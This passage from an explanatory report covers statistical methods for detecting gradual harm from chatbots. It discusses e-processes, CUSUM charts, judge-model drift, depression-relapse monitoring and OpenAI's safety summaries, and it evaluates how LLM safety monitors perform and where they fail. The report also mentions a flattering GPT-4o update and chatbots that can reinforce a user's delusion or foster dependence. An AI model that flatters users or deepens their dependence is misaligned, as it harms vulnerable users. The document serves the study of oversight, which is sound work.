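The University of Washington's account of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows why the harm boundary matters even when nobody expects harm. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are associated with a higher risk of death, so doctors were confident that suppressing them with drugs would save lives. The investigators proposed to test only for benefit, but the trial's monitoring committee added a boundary for harm. By April 1989, 48 patients had died suddenly or had a cardiac arrest, and 35 of them were taking the drugs. The z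 value was −3.22, past the harm boundary of −2.97, after only 16% of the expected events. The trial dropped two of the drugs and continued with a third, this time allowing a 5% error rate for harm and 2.5% for benefit. It later stopped the third drug too.

The drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which doctors could easily measure, but worsened the outcome that mattered. User ratings could mislead a chatbot provider in the same way, as they did when OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update.

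For the memory feature, the provider could use a Pocock boundary with a 5% error rate for harm and an O'Brien–Fleming boundary with a 2.5% error rate for benefit. With five looks, the harm boundary would be 2.122. The first z of 2.1 would be just below it, and the provider would stop at the second look. However, if the feature had no effect, the provider would falsely find harm or benefit up to 7.5% of the time.

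### When a difference is too small to matter

Clinical trials usually struggle to enroll enough patients to detect an effect, but a large chatbot provider has so many users that almost any change to a product will produce a significant difference in something. For example, suppose 10.1% of users with the memory feature become more dependent, compared with 10.0% of those without it. A test with 10,000 users in each group gives a z of about 0.2. With 5 million in each group, z is 5.3, which is past every boundary in the table.

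The provider therefore needs to decide beforehand what difference is worth acting on, and test whether the true difference is larger than that. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends this kind of test for medical prediction software. The test starts from the assumption that performance has fallen by no more than a set tolerance, and raises an alarm only if the data contradict this. For the memory feature, the provider would subtract the tolerance from the observed difference before dividing by the standard error, the typical size of chance variation in that difference. With a tolerance of half a percentage point and 5 million users per group, an observed difference of 0.1 points gives a z far below zero, while 0.6 points gives about 5.

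The right tolerance depends on how serious the outcome is. Half a percentage point may be reasonable for a modest rise in a dependence score. For suicidal crises it would be indefensible, because among 5 million people it would allow 25,000 more to be in crisis. Even an increase of one in 10,000 would mean 500 more.

### Betting against "no drift"

Group boundaries limit the error rate only at the checks the provider planned, whereas an e-process limits it no matter how often or why anyone checks. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) explains an e-process as a series of bets.

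The provider starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that memory does harm. Each time two users finish, one from each group, it stakes a fraction λ of its money. If only the user with memory has become more dependent, the provider wins the stake. If only the other user has, it loses the stake. If both have or neither has, nothing changes. After n pairs, the provider has

E_n = (1 + λD₁) × (1 + λD₂) × … × (1 + λD_n)

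where D is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. If memory makes no difference, wins and losses are equally likely, so each bet is fair and the provider's average wealth stays at $1. If memory does harm, wins are more common and the money tends to grow. The wealth E_n is the e-process, and a large value is evidence against "no drift".

Ville's inequality, published in 1939, shows that if there is no drift, the chance that the wealth *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. The provider therefore raises an alarm at $20 to keep the error rate to 5%, or at $40 to keep it to 2.5%.

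Suppose many gamblers each start with $1, play a fair game, cannot go into debt and go home on reaching $20. A fair game cannot raise their average wealth above $1. If more than one in 20 reached $20, their money alone would bring the average above $1. So at most one in 20 can reach $20, however often anyone counts the money.

*Mitigating the Winner's Curse While Controlling Multiplicity* (2026) simulated drug trials with several doses. A cutoff meant for a single final analysis, when applied after every 10 patients from the hundredth onwards, gave false findings in 20.9% of trials. An e-process, which could be checked at any update, gave them in 0.8%.

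The provider may change its stake as it learns, as long as it sets each stake before seeing the next result. A poor choice of stake doesn't raise the error rate, but it can make the test likely to miss a real effect. In a simulated trial by Sokolova and Sokolov, the test detected a real effect 72% of the time with the best stake, 31%, but only 12% of the time with a stake of 10%, because the money grew too slowly.

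For the memory feature, suppose the true rates are 11.3% and 10%. The formula in the same paper gives a best stake of about 7%. At that stake, the provider would need roughly 8,300 pairs of users to reach $40, although any single run could take many more or far fewer. This is similar to the 8,000 users per group at which the O'Brien–Fleming rule stopped in the worked example.

### A fixed number of looks or no end date

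Being able to look at any time lowers power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect. Sokolova and Sokolov simulated trials with up to 200 patients in each group and response rates of 45% and 30%. With five planned looks, an O'Brien–Fleming-type boundary had 87% power and the e-process had 69%. When they cut the difference from 15 points to 10, power fell to 55% and 26%, respectively. In the simulated school trial in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, the e-process had detected the effect in 48% of runs by 400 pupils per group, compared with about 81% for a single test planned for that size.

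*Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) argues that much of this loss is avoidable. In its method, the researcher first plans an ordinary test with a fixed maximum number of observations. At any point before reaching that maximum, the researcher can calculate how likely the final test is to find an effect, assuming there is no effect in the remaining data. If this probability is high enough, the researcher can stop. In one comparison, the power was 0.90 for the ordinary test, 0.91 for the new method with a maximum sample size about 2% larger, and 0.44 for an e-process.

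The new method allows unlimited looks only up to its planned end, while an e-process can run forever. A provider that tests a feature for six months before release has a natural end date, so using an e-process would waste data. For a feature that is already live and has no end date, the e-process guarantee is worth the extra data. Holmes and Walker say that e-processes often need nearly twice as many observations to match an ordinary test. Doubling the sample is expensive for a hospital studying stroke patients but easy for a large provider studying chatbot users, unless the outcome is very rare.

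Like Wald's test, an e-process is slow to detect harm that begins after a long uneventful period. With the stake above, 10,000 uneventful pairs would typically reduce the provider's $1 to about 1.5 cents. If a model update then made memory harmful, the provider would need almost 18,000 more pairs to reach $40, instead of the 8,300 it would need starting from $1.

One solution, modeled on the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, is to start a new $1 bet at every observation and add up the money from all of them. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach, which belongs to a family of methods called e-detectors. Its guarantee is weaker. A threshold of 20 ensures only that the average run length without drift is at least 20 observations, which is very short, instead of limiting the chance of ever raising a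 false alarm to 5%. Guaranteeing an average of at least 10,000 observations requires a threshold of 10,000. A provider therefore has to choose between a limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm and a quick response to changes that begin late.

### Are simple thresholds good enough?

The choice of statistical method may matter less than the quality of the scores. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares two e-process monitors with a much simpler rule. A second model scores the output for safety after each step, and the simple rule raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. The researchers used examples labeled safe or unsafe to set the threshold so that it would flag no more than a chosen share of the safe ones. One version stays within that limit on average, and a stricter version does so with high probability.

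The tests covered step-by-step solutions to math problems, single replies to harmful requests, and conversations in which people tried to provoke a model into harmful behavior. The simple rule was competitive on all three. It caught the most unsafe cases among the single replies, while one of the e-process monitors did best on the conversations. The simple rule also raised its alarms earlier, on average about halfway through a wrong math solution. That average includes only the cases each monitor caught, so a monitor that catches difficult cases late will look slower than one that misses them.

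One e-process monitor exceeded its permitted false alarm rate on one model's math solutions when that rate was set at 5% or 10%. Ville's inequality limits false alarms only for an exact e-process, and this monitor's was approximate because it had to estimate from examples how likely each series of scores was in safe and unsafe cases. A provider would have to make similar estimates from its own data.

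The scoring model mattered more than the choice of rule. The monitors caught nearly all the harmful single replies with a scorer trained for the task, but fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations with a general-purpose safety classifier. On the math problems, Schirmer and colleagues also replaced the scorer with the answering model's own confidence, which takes almost no extra work to obtain. At a permitted false alarm rate of about 30%, this cut the share of errors caught from over 90% to around 50%.

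These results don't carry over to months of use, because every test case was a single answer or a single conversation. The simple rule also looks for one bad score, whereas in gradual drift every score can be unremarkable, as Tom's were. Setting its threshold requires labeled examples similar to the cases it will monitor, so a provider would need many months-long relationships that someone had judged healthy or harmful. The study is a good reason to try a simple threshold first within a session, but it doesn't show which method is better across sessions.

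### What a live product may lack

The memory example was convenient because it had a random comparison group, an outcome chosen in advance and one result from each user. A product already in use may have none of these.

A provider loses its comparison group when it gives a feature such as memory to everyone. If users can choose to turn memory on, those who do will differ from those who don't, and a stopping boundary doesn't correct for this. The provider could withhold the feature from a small random group for several months after launch, but it would still have to account for people who leave. If memory makes lonely users more likely to stay, the memory group will contain more lonely people at week eight even if memory has made nobody lonelier. Surveying everyone originally assigned to the two groups would help, since people who have left have no sessions to score.

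A provider can also compare models without assigning users to groups. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that gives the same prompts to an old and a new version of a model, scores both sets of replies and bets on the difference. The researchers removed the safety training from three models and tested whether the replies had become more toxic. For one of the models, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, with false alarms below 5%. The test can allow for small changes. But it measures only how the model's answers to those prompts have changed, not what happens to people who talk to the model for months.

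If the provider has no comparison group, it can compare today's conversations with a sample from an earlier period. Zhou and colleagues found that as few as 30 earlier examples were enough to control false alarms in their tests. The cause of a change would then be uncertain, because a holiday or a frightening news story can alter conversations as much as a new feature can.

A provider can't easily choose an outcome in advance when nobody knows what form the harm will take. If it ran a separate test at the 5% level for each of the 28 codes that Moore and colleagues used, and the codes were unrelated, it would have a 76% chance of at least one false finding even with a single look. Dividing the 5% among the codes controls the overall error rate but makes each test less sensitive. With e-processes, the provider can average the wealth from all 28 bets and raise an alarm when the average reaches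 $20. This is valid however the codes are related, but a single code would have to reach about $560 to raise the alarm on its own.

Zhou and colleagues propose a more flexible method, which can revise what it looks for after every observation as long as it commits to each bet before seeing the next observation. This matters because a narrow fixed measure may miss changes it wasn't built for, while a broad one detects each change less well. On three real datasets, including one from an AI that writes medical notes, the method found changes faster than fixed measures did at the same false alarm level. Its guarantee is approximate and improves with the size of the earlier sample.

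Independence is the easiest requirement to violate by accident. If the provider had counted sessions instead of users, the sample would have looked much larger than it was, because one person's sessions resemble each other. With 20 sessions per user and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the usual correction divides z by about 2.6, so a z of 2.6 would fall to 1.0, which is well within chance variation. Recording one result per user avoids this error.

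Users can also affect one another, for example by sharing prompts that give a chatbot a particular personality. If users whose chatbot has memory share such prompts with users whose chatbot doesn't, the two groups become more alike and the test underestimates the effect. Xie adds that users adapt to earlier replies and that model updates change later ones, so data from different months may not be comparable. Random assignment gives some protection that following a single group over time does not, because an update or a change of judge model reaches both groups at once.

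## How well does tracking over time work on real people and real conversations?

The error rates and run lengths of these methods come from mathematics and simulation, where the statistician chooses when drift begins. Researchers have started testing them on conversations with AI, but so far only on single long chats, streams of separate replies, and short series of sessions. Psychiatry and public health have longer records of real people.

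### Conversations that declined from the first turn

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested whether a monitor could give early warning of failure. Şenol built conversations of 100 turns in which a model has to keep track of something, such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses. Each turn reports an event, such as a delivery, and asks a question with one correct answer. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each had 30 of these conversations. In 18 of them, the difficulty of the questions changed at scheduled turns, and the monitor had to detect the change. The difficulty stayed the same in the other 12, which Şenol used to set the alarm thresholds, aiming for a false alarm in no more than 5% of them.

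However, accuracy fell in every type of conversation, from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions never became harder. When Şenol replaced the transcript with a correct summary of the current state, accuracy after turn 20 in the easy, unchanging conversations was 82–86%, compared with 10–14% with the full transcript. The summary is shorter, leaves out the model's earlier mistakes and contains the right numbers, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered most.

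The conversations meant to show no change therefore contained the largest change in the experiment. Most configurations of the monitors that tracked accuracy had no threshold that met the 5% target. Monitors that tracked other measures detected at most 11% of the scheduled changes within 33 turns.

Those alarms were counted as false because nobody had scheduled a change, but the model really was getting worse, and a provider would have wanted to know. It was a mistake to assume that a conversation without a planned change shows normal behavior. A provider would make the same mistake by treating a user's first 20 sessions as healthy because nobody had complained about them.

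The correct answers usually aren't available in a live system, so Şenol also tested measures that don't need them. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, the similarity between its repeated replies to the same question rose from 0.94 to 0.98, and the logical coherence of its reasoning fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. A model can reason coherently from the same wrong total every time. A chatbot could plausibly do the same with a user's delusion, so a provider shouldn't take steady, coherent replies as a sign that a relationship is healthy.

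### A second attempt with a CUSUM

The original monitor also averaged 20 turns at a time and ignored the first 20 averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, even though some scheduled changes came at turn 34. Şenol later ran a CUSUM on the scores of individual turns in the conversations with correct summaries, using turns 1 to 30 as the baseline. These conversations had not collapsed. Şenol set the thresholds on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to the other two models.

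When tracking accuracy, the CUSUM detected 13 to 15 of the 18 scheduled changes in each model. It raised no false alarms in GPT-4o-mini's 12 unchanging conversations but three in Llama-3's, so a threshold that suited one model did not suit another. A provider would need to recheck its thresholds whenever it replaced the chatbot's model.

When the CUSUM tracked coherence, which needs no answer key, it raised only one false alarm in 36 unchanging conversations but detected just 18 of the 54 scheduled changes. In the few conversations where both measures raised an alarm, the coherence alarm typically came 27 turns after the accuracy alarm for Llama-3 and 10 turns after it for Gemma, which is too late to serve as a warning.

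One conversation also contains little information. In Şenol's simulations, a monitor that followed a single conversation had an 80% chance of detecting a change within 33 turns only if accuracy dropped by about 50 percentage points, while the scheduled drops were 10 to 30 points. Averaging six conversations at each turn brought the detectable drop down to 20 points, and averaging 18 brought it to 10. This favors monitoring groups of users, as a provider would after a product change. Monitoring one person could work better than these results suggest, because the simulations scored each turn only as right or wrong, and a graded score can carry more information.

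The models in this experiment are much less capable than current ones. Even the hardest questions were too easy to be a useful test of a newer model, Gemma 4 31B. Today's chatbots may therefore not collapse in this way, but a much smaller decline can still contaminate a baseline.

### Did the chatbot change, or the judge?

A provider that scores sessions with a judge model also has to watch for changes in the judge. If the model belongs to another company, that company may update it without notice. A rise in dependence scores could then mean that users have become more dependent, or that the updated judge labels more behavior as dependence.

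*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with a fixed set of reference items that people have already rated. The current judge rescores one of these items at regular intervals. Because the items and human ratings never change, any shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings must come from a change in the judge.

Li tested this on streams of 1,200 items, with a change after item 300. One set of streams used an AI assistant's replies and the other summaries of posts. After every five items, the judge rescored one of 200 reference items. In one test, the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which moved its average scores by at most about 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. The table compares three ways of watching the reference scores, with results for replies first and summaries second.

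| Method | Streams with a false alarm when nothing changed | Streams in which it detected the new judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling test without correction | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% |
| Calibrated Page–Hinkley test | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% |
| e-process | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% |

After every new score, the rolling test compares a window of recent scores with the baseline at the 5% level, up to 240 times per stream, with no correction for repeated testing. In the 60 streams of replies where the judge changed, the test raised an alarm before the change in 16 and after it in 44. It also raises an alarm three times out of four when nothing has changed, so an engineer can learn very little from it.

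The Page–Hinkley test is a close relative of the CUSUM. Li set its threshold using 60 other streams without a change, which kept false alarms rare but made the test miss most of the subtle changes. The e-process raised fewer false alarms, missed fewer subtle changes, and needed no such streams. But it was slow, with a typical delay of about 500 items for replies and 555 for summaries, or roughly 100 rescored reference items.

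Li also changed the judge's instructions to make it stricter, which lowered the main stream's scores and could make a healthy product look worse. Li's rule attributes the drop in scores to the judge if the reference items trigger an alarm before the main monitor does, or within a set number of items afterwards. With a waiting period of 300 items, the rule correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 streams of replies and in all the streams of summaries.

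These results depend on having enough reference items. With only 50 of them and one rescoring every 20 items, the e-process detected the new judge version in 7% of streams. In a test with a larger, artificial change in the judge, the system then wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 streams. A provider that used too few reference items could therefore withdraw a good update.

For drift in relationships, the reference set would have to contain whole sessions, including long and emotional ones, from people who had agreed to this use. Li's method averages over topics, so it could miss a judge that had changed only in how it scores romantic or religious conversations. Human standards can also change, and then people have to rate the items again. The method also detects only changes in the judge's scoring, so it would miss a judge that has always scored enthusiasm as dependence.

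### Ten sessions with a voice agent

In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026) had 24 students talk for about five minutes on each of ten days with InteLLA, a voice agent that remembered their earlier conversations. After each session, the students rated five aspects of the relationship from 1 to 7, including how much they enjoyed it and how comfortable they felt discussing personal matters.

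The researchers looked for turning points, which they called "crashes" and "surges". A crash was a change in a rating from one session to the next that was more than one standard deviation below the average change, and a surge was a change more than one standard deviation above it. They trained a model to identify these events from 351 features of the participants' words, voices and faces, and tested it on participants who were not in the training data.

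They measured success with the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average share of flags that are correct as the model adds less confident flags. Random guessing scores about the same as the event's frequency. Across the five ratings, crashes made up 13% of the changes between sessions, and the model averaged 0.14 at detecting them. Surges made up 17%, and it averaged 0.22. When predicting events one session ahead, it averaged 0.16 for crashes and 0.18 for surges.

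So the model was slightly better than guessing at recognizing surges and hardly better at recognizing crashes. Sumida and colleagues call the system a proof of concept. They also report that crashes in some ratings were easier to forecast than to detect, but with 18 to 35 crashes per rating, such differences could easily be due to chance. They suggest that an agent could watch for drift across sessions to prevent crashes.

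The definition of a turning point also excludes gradual drift. Comfort with personal disclosure was the only rating with a statistically reliable trend, rising by 0.08 points per session. This adds up to about 0.7 points over the whole study, but a single 0.08-point step is too small to count as a surge.

In the study, a session with one extra point of enjoyment was followed by one with 0.36 extra points, even after the researchers removed stable differences between people. Such estimates tend to be too low when there are only ten sessions per person. A provider should therefore expect neighboring sessions to resemble each other rather than be independent.

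Some changes may be sudden. In an interview, one participant explained that after InteLLA forgot their cat's name, they stopped trying to build a relationship and treated the sessions as speaking practice.

### Personal charts for relapse into depression

Psychiatrists have better data on individuals, because patients can rate the same feeling several times a day for months. Smit and Snippe (2023), in *Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence*, studied 41 people who had recovered from depression and were coming off antidepressants. Participants received phone prompts five times a day for four months to rate how restless they felt. The researchers averaged each person's answers by day and tracked them on an individual EWMA chart, using the first 28 days as the baseline.

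Depressive symptoms returned in 22 people. The charts detected a rise in restlessness in 15 of them (68%) and in 5 of the 19 who stayed well (26%). For 10 of the 15, the rise was detected at least a month before the relapse, which would give a doctor time to act, for example by slowing the reduction in medication.

The false alarm rate is what we would expect from the charts' design. Smit and Snippe chose limits that give a false alarm every 318 days on average, and they monitored people for about three months after the baseline. At that rate, about a quarter of people would get a false alarm. About five of the 22 people who relapsed would likewise have had an alarm by chance, so the 15 detections overstate how well the charts work. The difference between the two groups is still larger than chance would usually produce.

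More worryingly, another 18 people showed a significant fall in restlessness. Altogether, 38 of the 41 moved above or below their baseline range, far too many to attribute to chance. The baseline is probably the problem, because it covered an unusual month in which people were reducing their medication to zero.

Which feeling is tracked also matters. *Recurrence of depression can be foreseen by monitoring mental states* (2023) applied the same kind of chart to other ratings from a group with the same numbers of people and relapses.

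| Feeling tracked | Alarms among the 22 who relapsed | Alarms among the 19 who stayed well |
|---|---|---|
| Restlessness | 15 (68%) | 5 (26%) |
| Worry and negative thoughts about oneself | 18 (82%) | 8 (42%) |
| Stress, irritation and restlessness combined | 10 (45%) | 2 (11%) |

No row has both the fewest missed relapses and the fewest false alarms, so a clinic would have to decide which it minds more. The results held up when the researchers changed the charts' settings, but not when they used fewer ratings per day. This matters for chatbots because many users have only a few sessions a week. A later study, *Monitoring emotional intensity and variability to forecast depression recurrence in real time*, also has 41 participants and 22 relapses. It probably used the same people, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

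A chart that tracks the obvious symptom can also raise the alarm too late. *The Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Procedure for Detecting Changes* describes one patient who began reducing his medication on day 42, after his baseline had ended. His restlessness crossed the limit on day 51, about 11 weeks before his depressive symptoms jumped around day 127. His ratings of feeling "down" did not stay above the limit until day 139. But the early restlessness may have been a reaction to the reduction in medication.

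Schreuder, Schat and Ceulemans (2026) also point out, in *Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for context*, that people feel worse after bad events and usually better at weekends, but standard charts use one fixed normal range. In simulations, they gave each person separate baselines for days with and without a bad event, and for weekdays and weekends. These charts detected depression up to 16 days earlier on average, with about the same rate of false alarms.

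A provider could easily keep separate baselines for weekdays and weekends. Adjusting for events in a user's life is riskier. If a chatbot encourages a user to quarrel with her sister, and the provider then treats the quarrel as an outside event that explains her distress, the adjustment will hide some of the harm.

These patients differ from chatbot users in ways that made the task easier. They answered the same question at regular times, typically completing almost 90% of the questionnaires. The researchers left out 28 of the original 69 participants, partly because some gave too few answers and others relapsed too early to test. More than half of the rest relapsed within months, and three raters agreed on when each relapse began. A chatbot provider has only what users choose to write, and a user who stops writing during a bad month leaves nothing to score.

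### Early detection from Reddit posts

Text that people write for their own reasons is closer to the data a provider has. eRisk, an annual research competition, gives teams a person's Reddit discussions one at a time, and after each one the team's system can wait or raise a final alert. *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025* (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 102 people with depression and 807 without. The best system flagged 94% of the people with depression, and 77% of its alerts were correct, which implies about 29 false alarms among the 807, or 4%. Half of its correct alerts came within eight discussions.

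This looks much better than the depression charts, but it measures something different. The data label each person as depressed or not but don't include the date the depression began, so nobody can calculate a lead time. Depressed users had about 400 discussions each, spread over more than four years on average. A system that raises an alert after eight of them has very little earlier behavior to compare against, so it has recognized someone who writes like a depressed person rather than detected much of a change. A chatbot provider could use such a system to find users who already showed strong signs of depression when monitoring began.

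A system can also easily catch nearly everyone with depression if false alarms don't matter. Several systems caught 100% of the people with depression, but only 11% of their alerts were correct. Since 11% of the people in the data had depression, those systems had flagged almost everybody.

*Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2* (Chiu, 2026) describes an entry in the next year's competition that raises an alert only after three confident readings in a row, so that a single emotional post doesn't trigger one. In the official test, one version caught 65% of the people with depression, and 80% of its alerts were correct. But in Chiu's own validation data, waiting for three readings instead of one reduced false alarms only from 17 to 16.

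Adding up evidence removes errors that vary from one message to the next, but the remaining errors were the same every time. In every version of the system, nine people without depression scored above 0.97 from the sixth or seventh discussion. They wrote with sympathy about other people's depression or about their own past episodes. Three people with depression never scored above 0.30 in hundreds of discussions.

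A personal baseline would help with some of these cases. Someone who has always written sympathetically about depression would have a high baseline, so their scores would not appear to change. But if a user began volunteering for a helpline and discussed it with a chatbot, her scores would rise and stay high, and a CUSUM would flag this as drift.

### Counting deaths

Tracking over time has been tried on deaths, which are easier to count than moods. In 2000, an English court convicted Harold Shipman, a family doctor, of murdering 15 of his patients. Statisticians later applied CUSUM methods to his patients' deaths to see whether routine monitoring could have exposed him earlier.

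The case can't be used to estimate sensitivity, because it contains only one murderer and he had already been identified. The lead time depends on the threshold and on how many deaths count as normal for such a practice, and the statistician has to choose both in hindsight. Finding the false alarm rate would require running the same chart on many innocent doctors, some of whom would have high death rates because they look after nursing homes.

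English hospitals have used such charts on current data. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* describes a system that covered about 135 hospital trusts and 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures, which makes about 16,500 possible charts. The system compared each patient's outcome with a predicted risk of death that accounted for factors such as age. Even if each chart produced one false alarm a century, the system would produce about 165 false alarms a year.

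A chatbot provider has more charts than this and weaker data. A hospital knows which patients have died and can estimate how many deaths to expect, but a chatbot provider rarely learns that a user has lost a job or been hospitalized, and it has no established figure for how dependent a healthy user should be.

### Which assumptions fail most often?

The assumption of a clean baseline causes the most trouble. It failed badly in Şenol's conversations, and probably in Smit and Snippe's study too. The eRisk systems and the voice-agent study had too little early data on each person to establish a baseline. Schat, Tuerlinckx and colleagues note that it is hard to collect enough data from one person while they are healthy, and investigated whether data from other healthy people could help.

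Dependence between observations is just as common but easier to handle. Smit and Snippe used daily averages to reduce it. When they analyzed the separate ratings instead, correcting for dependence where needed, they detected 73% of relapses with the same false alarm rate. An unstable judge is also manageable if the company pays for enough reference items.

Unknown outcomes are harder to deal with, because a provider needs them to find out whether its monitor works at all. If a monitor raises no alarms in n healthy records, the highest false alarm rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is

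1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 12 records, as in each of Şenol's models, this is 22%. Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 5% requires at least 59 healthy records with no alarms, and someone has to establish that all 59 users were healthy. Measuring sensitivity requires a similar number of users who came to harm, with the date each began to decline.

Medical registries have a partial solution for uncertain causes. *Monitoring time to event in registry data using CUSUMs* (Tran, Kvaløy and Kørner, 2026) covers cancer records in which the cause of death may be missing or wrong. It compares the patients' death rate with that of the general population and monitors the excess, which avoids having to decide which deaths the cancer caused. A chatbot provider could similarly compare the rate of crises among consenting users with the rate among similar people who don't use the chatbot. This would not identify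 the individuals who had been harmed. For that, the provider could ask volunteers the same few questions about sleep, friends and mood every month, and use their answers to date any decline.

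## What do AI companies do now when risk builds up over time?

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched ChatGPT conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. A year later the company had a system that carries warning signs from one conversation into the next.

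ChatGPT is the most popular chatbot, with over a billion weekly users by September 2026, so OpenAI's choices affect many people. Anthropic, Google and the makers of companion apps have their own safeguards, which can't be inferred from OpenAI's accounts of its practice.

### Notes carried between conversations

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) starts from the problem that a request can look ordinary to anyone who has not seen an earlier conversation. Most people who ask about a painkiller's side effects have a headache, but the question may need a different answer if the person asking wrote last week that she wanted to die.

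OpenAI uses safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier context that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to act on such context by calming the situation, refusing to give dangerous details or steering the user towards something safer. The notes are separate from ChatGPT's ordinary memory and are not meant to personalize its replies.

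Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to write a note, how much earlier conversation to take into account and how long ChatGPT should consider the note. OpenAI has not published the resulting rules, so outsiders don't know exactly what triggers a note or whether it lasts for days or months. The duration matters for detecting slow change, because ChatGPT can't use a note that expires after two weeks to connect a conversation in May to one in March.

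### What a 39% gain means

OpenAI tested the changes on simulated high-risk conversations and counted how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe reply. The table shows the reported improvements. The tests that spanned several conversations used GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time.

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
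| Several conversations | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI did not publish the success rates behind these figures. A 39% improvement could be a rise from 20% to 28%, which would leave most dangerous conversations badly handled, or from 70% to 97%.

The figures still imply that GPT-5.5 Instant failed at least 28% of the self-harm tests without the changes. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so one that rose by 39% was at most 72% to begin with. By the same reasoning, the model failed at least 34% of the tests on harm to others. If OpenAI meant percentage points, these minimums would be higher. The tests were deliberately difficult, so ChatGPT will have failed less often in ordinary use.

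The notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, across more than 4,000 evaluations. The accuracy average could mean that about two-thirds of the notes scored 4 and the rest 5, or that about one in six scored 1 and the rest 5. The difference matters because an error, such as wrongly recording a plan for suicide, can affect ChatGPT's replies until the note expires.

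OpenAI also doesn't report how often the system raises a false alarm by writing a note about someone who is not at risk. The company compared replies in everyday chats with and without the notes and found that users had no meaningful preference, which suggests that a note does little damage to an ordinary conversation. The comparison is weaker evidence about users like a crime novelist who has a mistaken note and asks how a poison works, and false alarms would bother these users most.

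### Acute danger and slow drift

Safety summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI may try similar methods in biology and cybersecurity, but it did not mention extending them to dependence or delusion. It has worked separately on psychosis, mania and unhealthy attachment, writing detailed guides to what such conversations look like and how the model should respond. It then used the guides to train the model and track its performance.

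A safety summary links one user's conversations, which is part of what a drift monitor needs. But it records events, so it can miss drift, which is a change in level. Tom's dependence scores stayed slightly above his baseline for eight sessions, yet he might never have written anything worth noting in a summary.

Neither the account of safety summaries nor OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a personal baseline, a running total of evidence or a correction for repeated checks. Human reviewers consider patterns of behavior over time, but they do so after an automated system has flagged an account or conversation, and gradual drift may never cause a flag.

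Published research from two other companies has a similar limit. Anthropic's study of 1.5 million Claude conversations examined one transcript at a time, and Microsoft's detector of risky behavior scores one reply at a time.

OpenAI does combine weak signals over many sessions, but to estimate whether a user is under 18. The signals include the account's age, the hours when the user is active, usage patterns, conversation topics and the age the user gave, according to *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a risk assessment by the Youth AI Safety Institute, which is part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media. Fried (2026) reports in *Not safe for kids* that the estimate can take up to two weeks. Constantin (2026) adds in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that the system now keeps checking new signals.

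So OpenAI can already draw a conclusion about a user from many sessions, even when no single session is enough. Age is easier to infer than drift, though, because adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers can prove their age, which shows OpenAI some of its errors. The company doesn't receive similar evidence of when a user became dependent.

### From a careful reply to a police referral

Once OpenAI has detected a risk, it has a range of possible responses. The table runs roughly from the mildest to the strongest.

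| Response | When OpenAI may use it | Who is told |
|---|---|---|
| More careful reply | Signs of danger in this conversation or an earlier one | The user |
| Suggested break | Extended use | The user |
| Ended chat | Fixation on violence or on seriously harming someone | The user |
| Paused account | Several chats ended for that reason | The user |
| Notice to a trusted contact or parent | Serious concern about self-harm, or a teenager in acute distress | The contact or parent |
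| Ban | Serious violation of the rules, such as planning violence | The user, and linked parents if a teenager's account is closed over violence |
| Police referral | Imminent and credible risk to others | The police |

Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models in September 2025. OpenAI said these models applied its safety guidelines more consistently.

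The suggested break is the only response in the table that depends on how much someone uses ChatGPT rather than on what they write. Safety researchers proposed it after OpenAI's joint study with MIT of heavy users. MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which carries more of the Khaleej Times article, reports that some people at the company thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI didn't act on the suggestion until months later, after reports of how badly some users had been affected.

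Even if those critics were right about the evidence, a company could reasonably remind users to take a break, because reading the reminder takes only a few seconds. Sending a message to the user's sister would require stronger evidence.

Automatically ended chats and paused accounts are newer. OpenAI announced them on October 30, 2026, and planned to introduce them over the following weeks.

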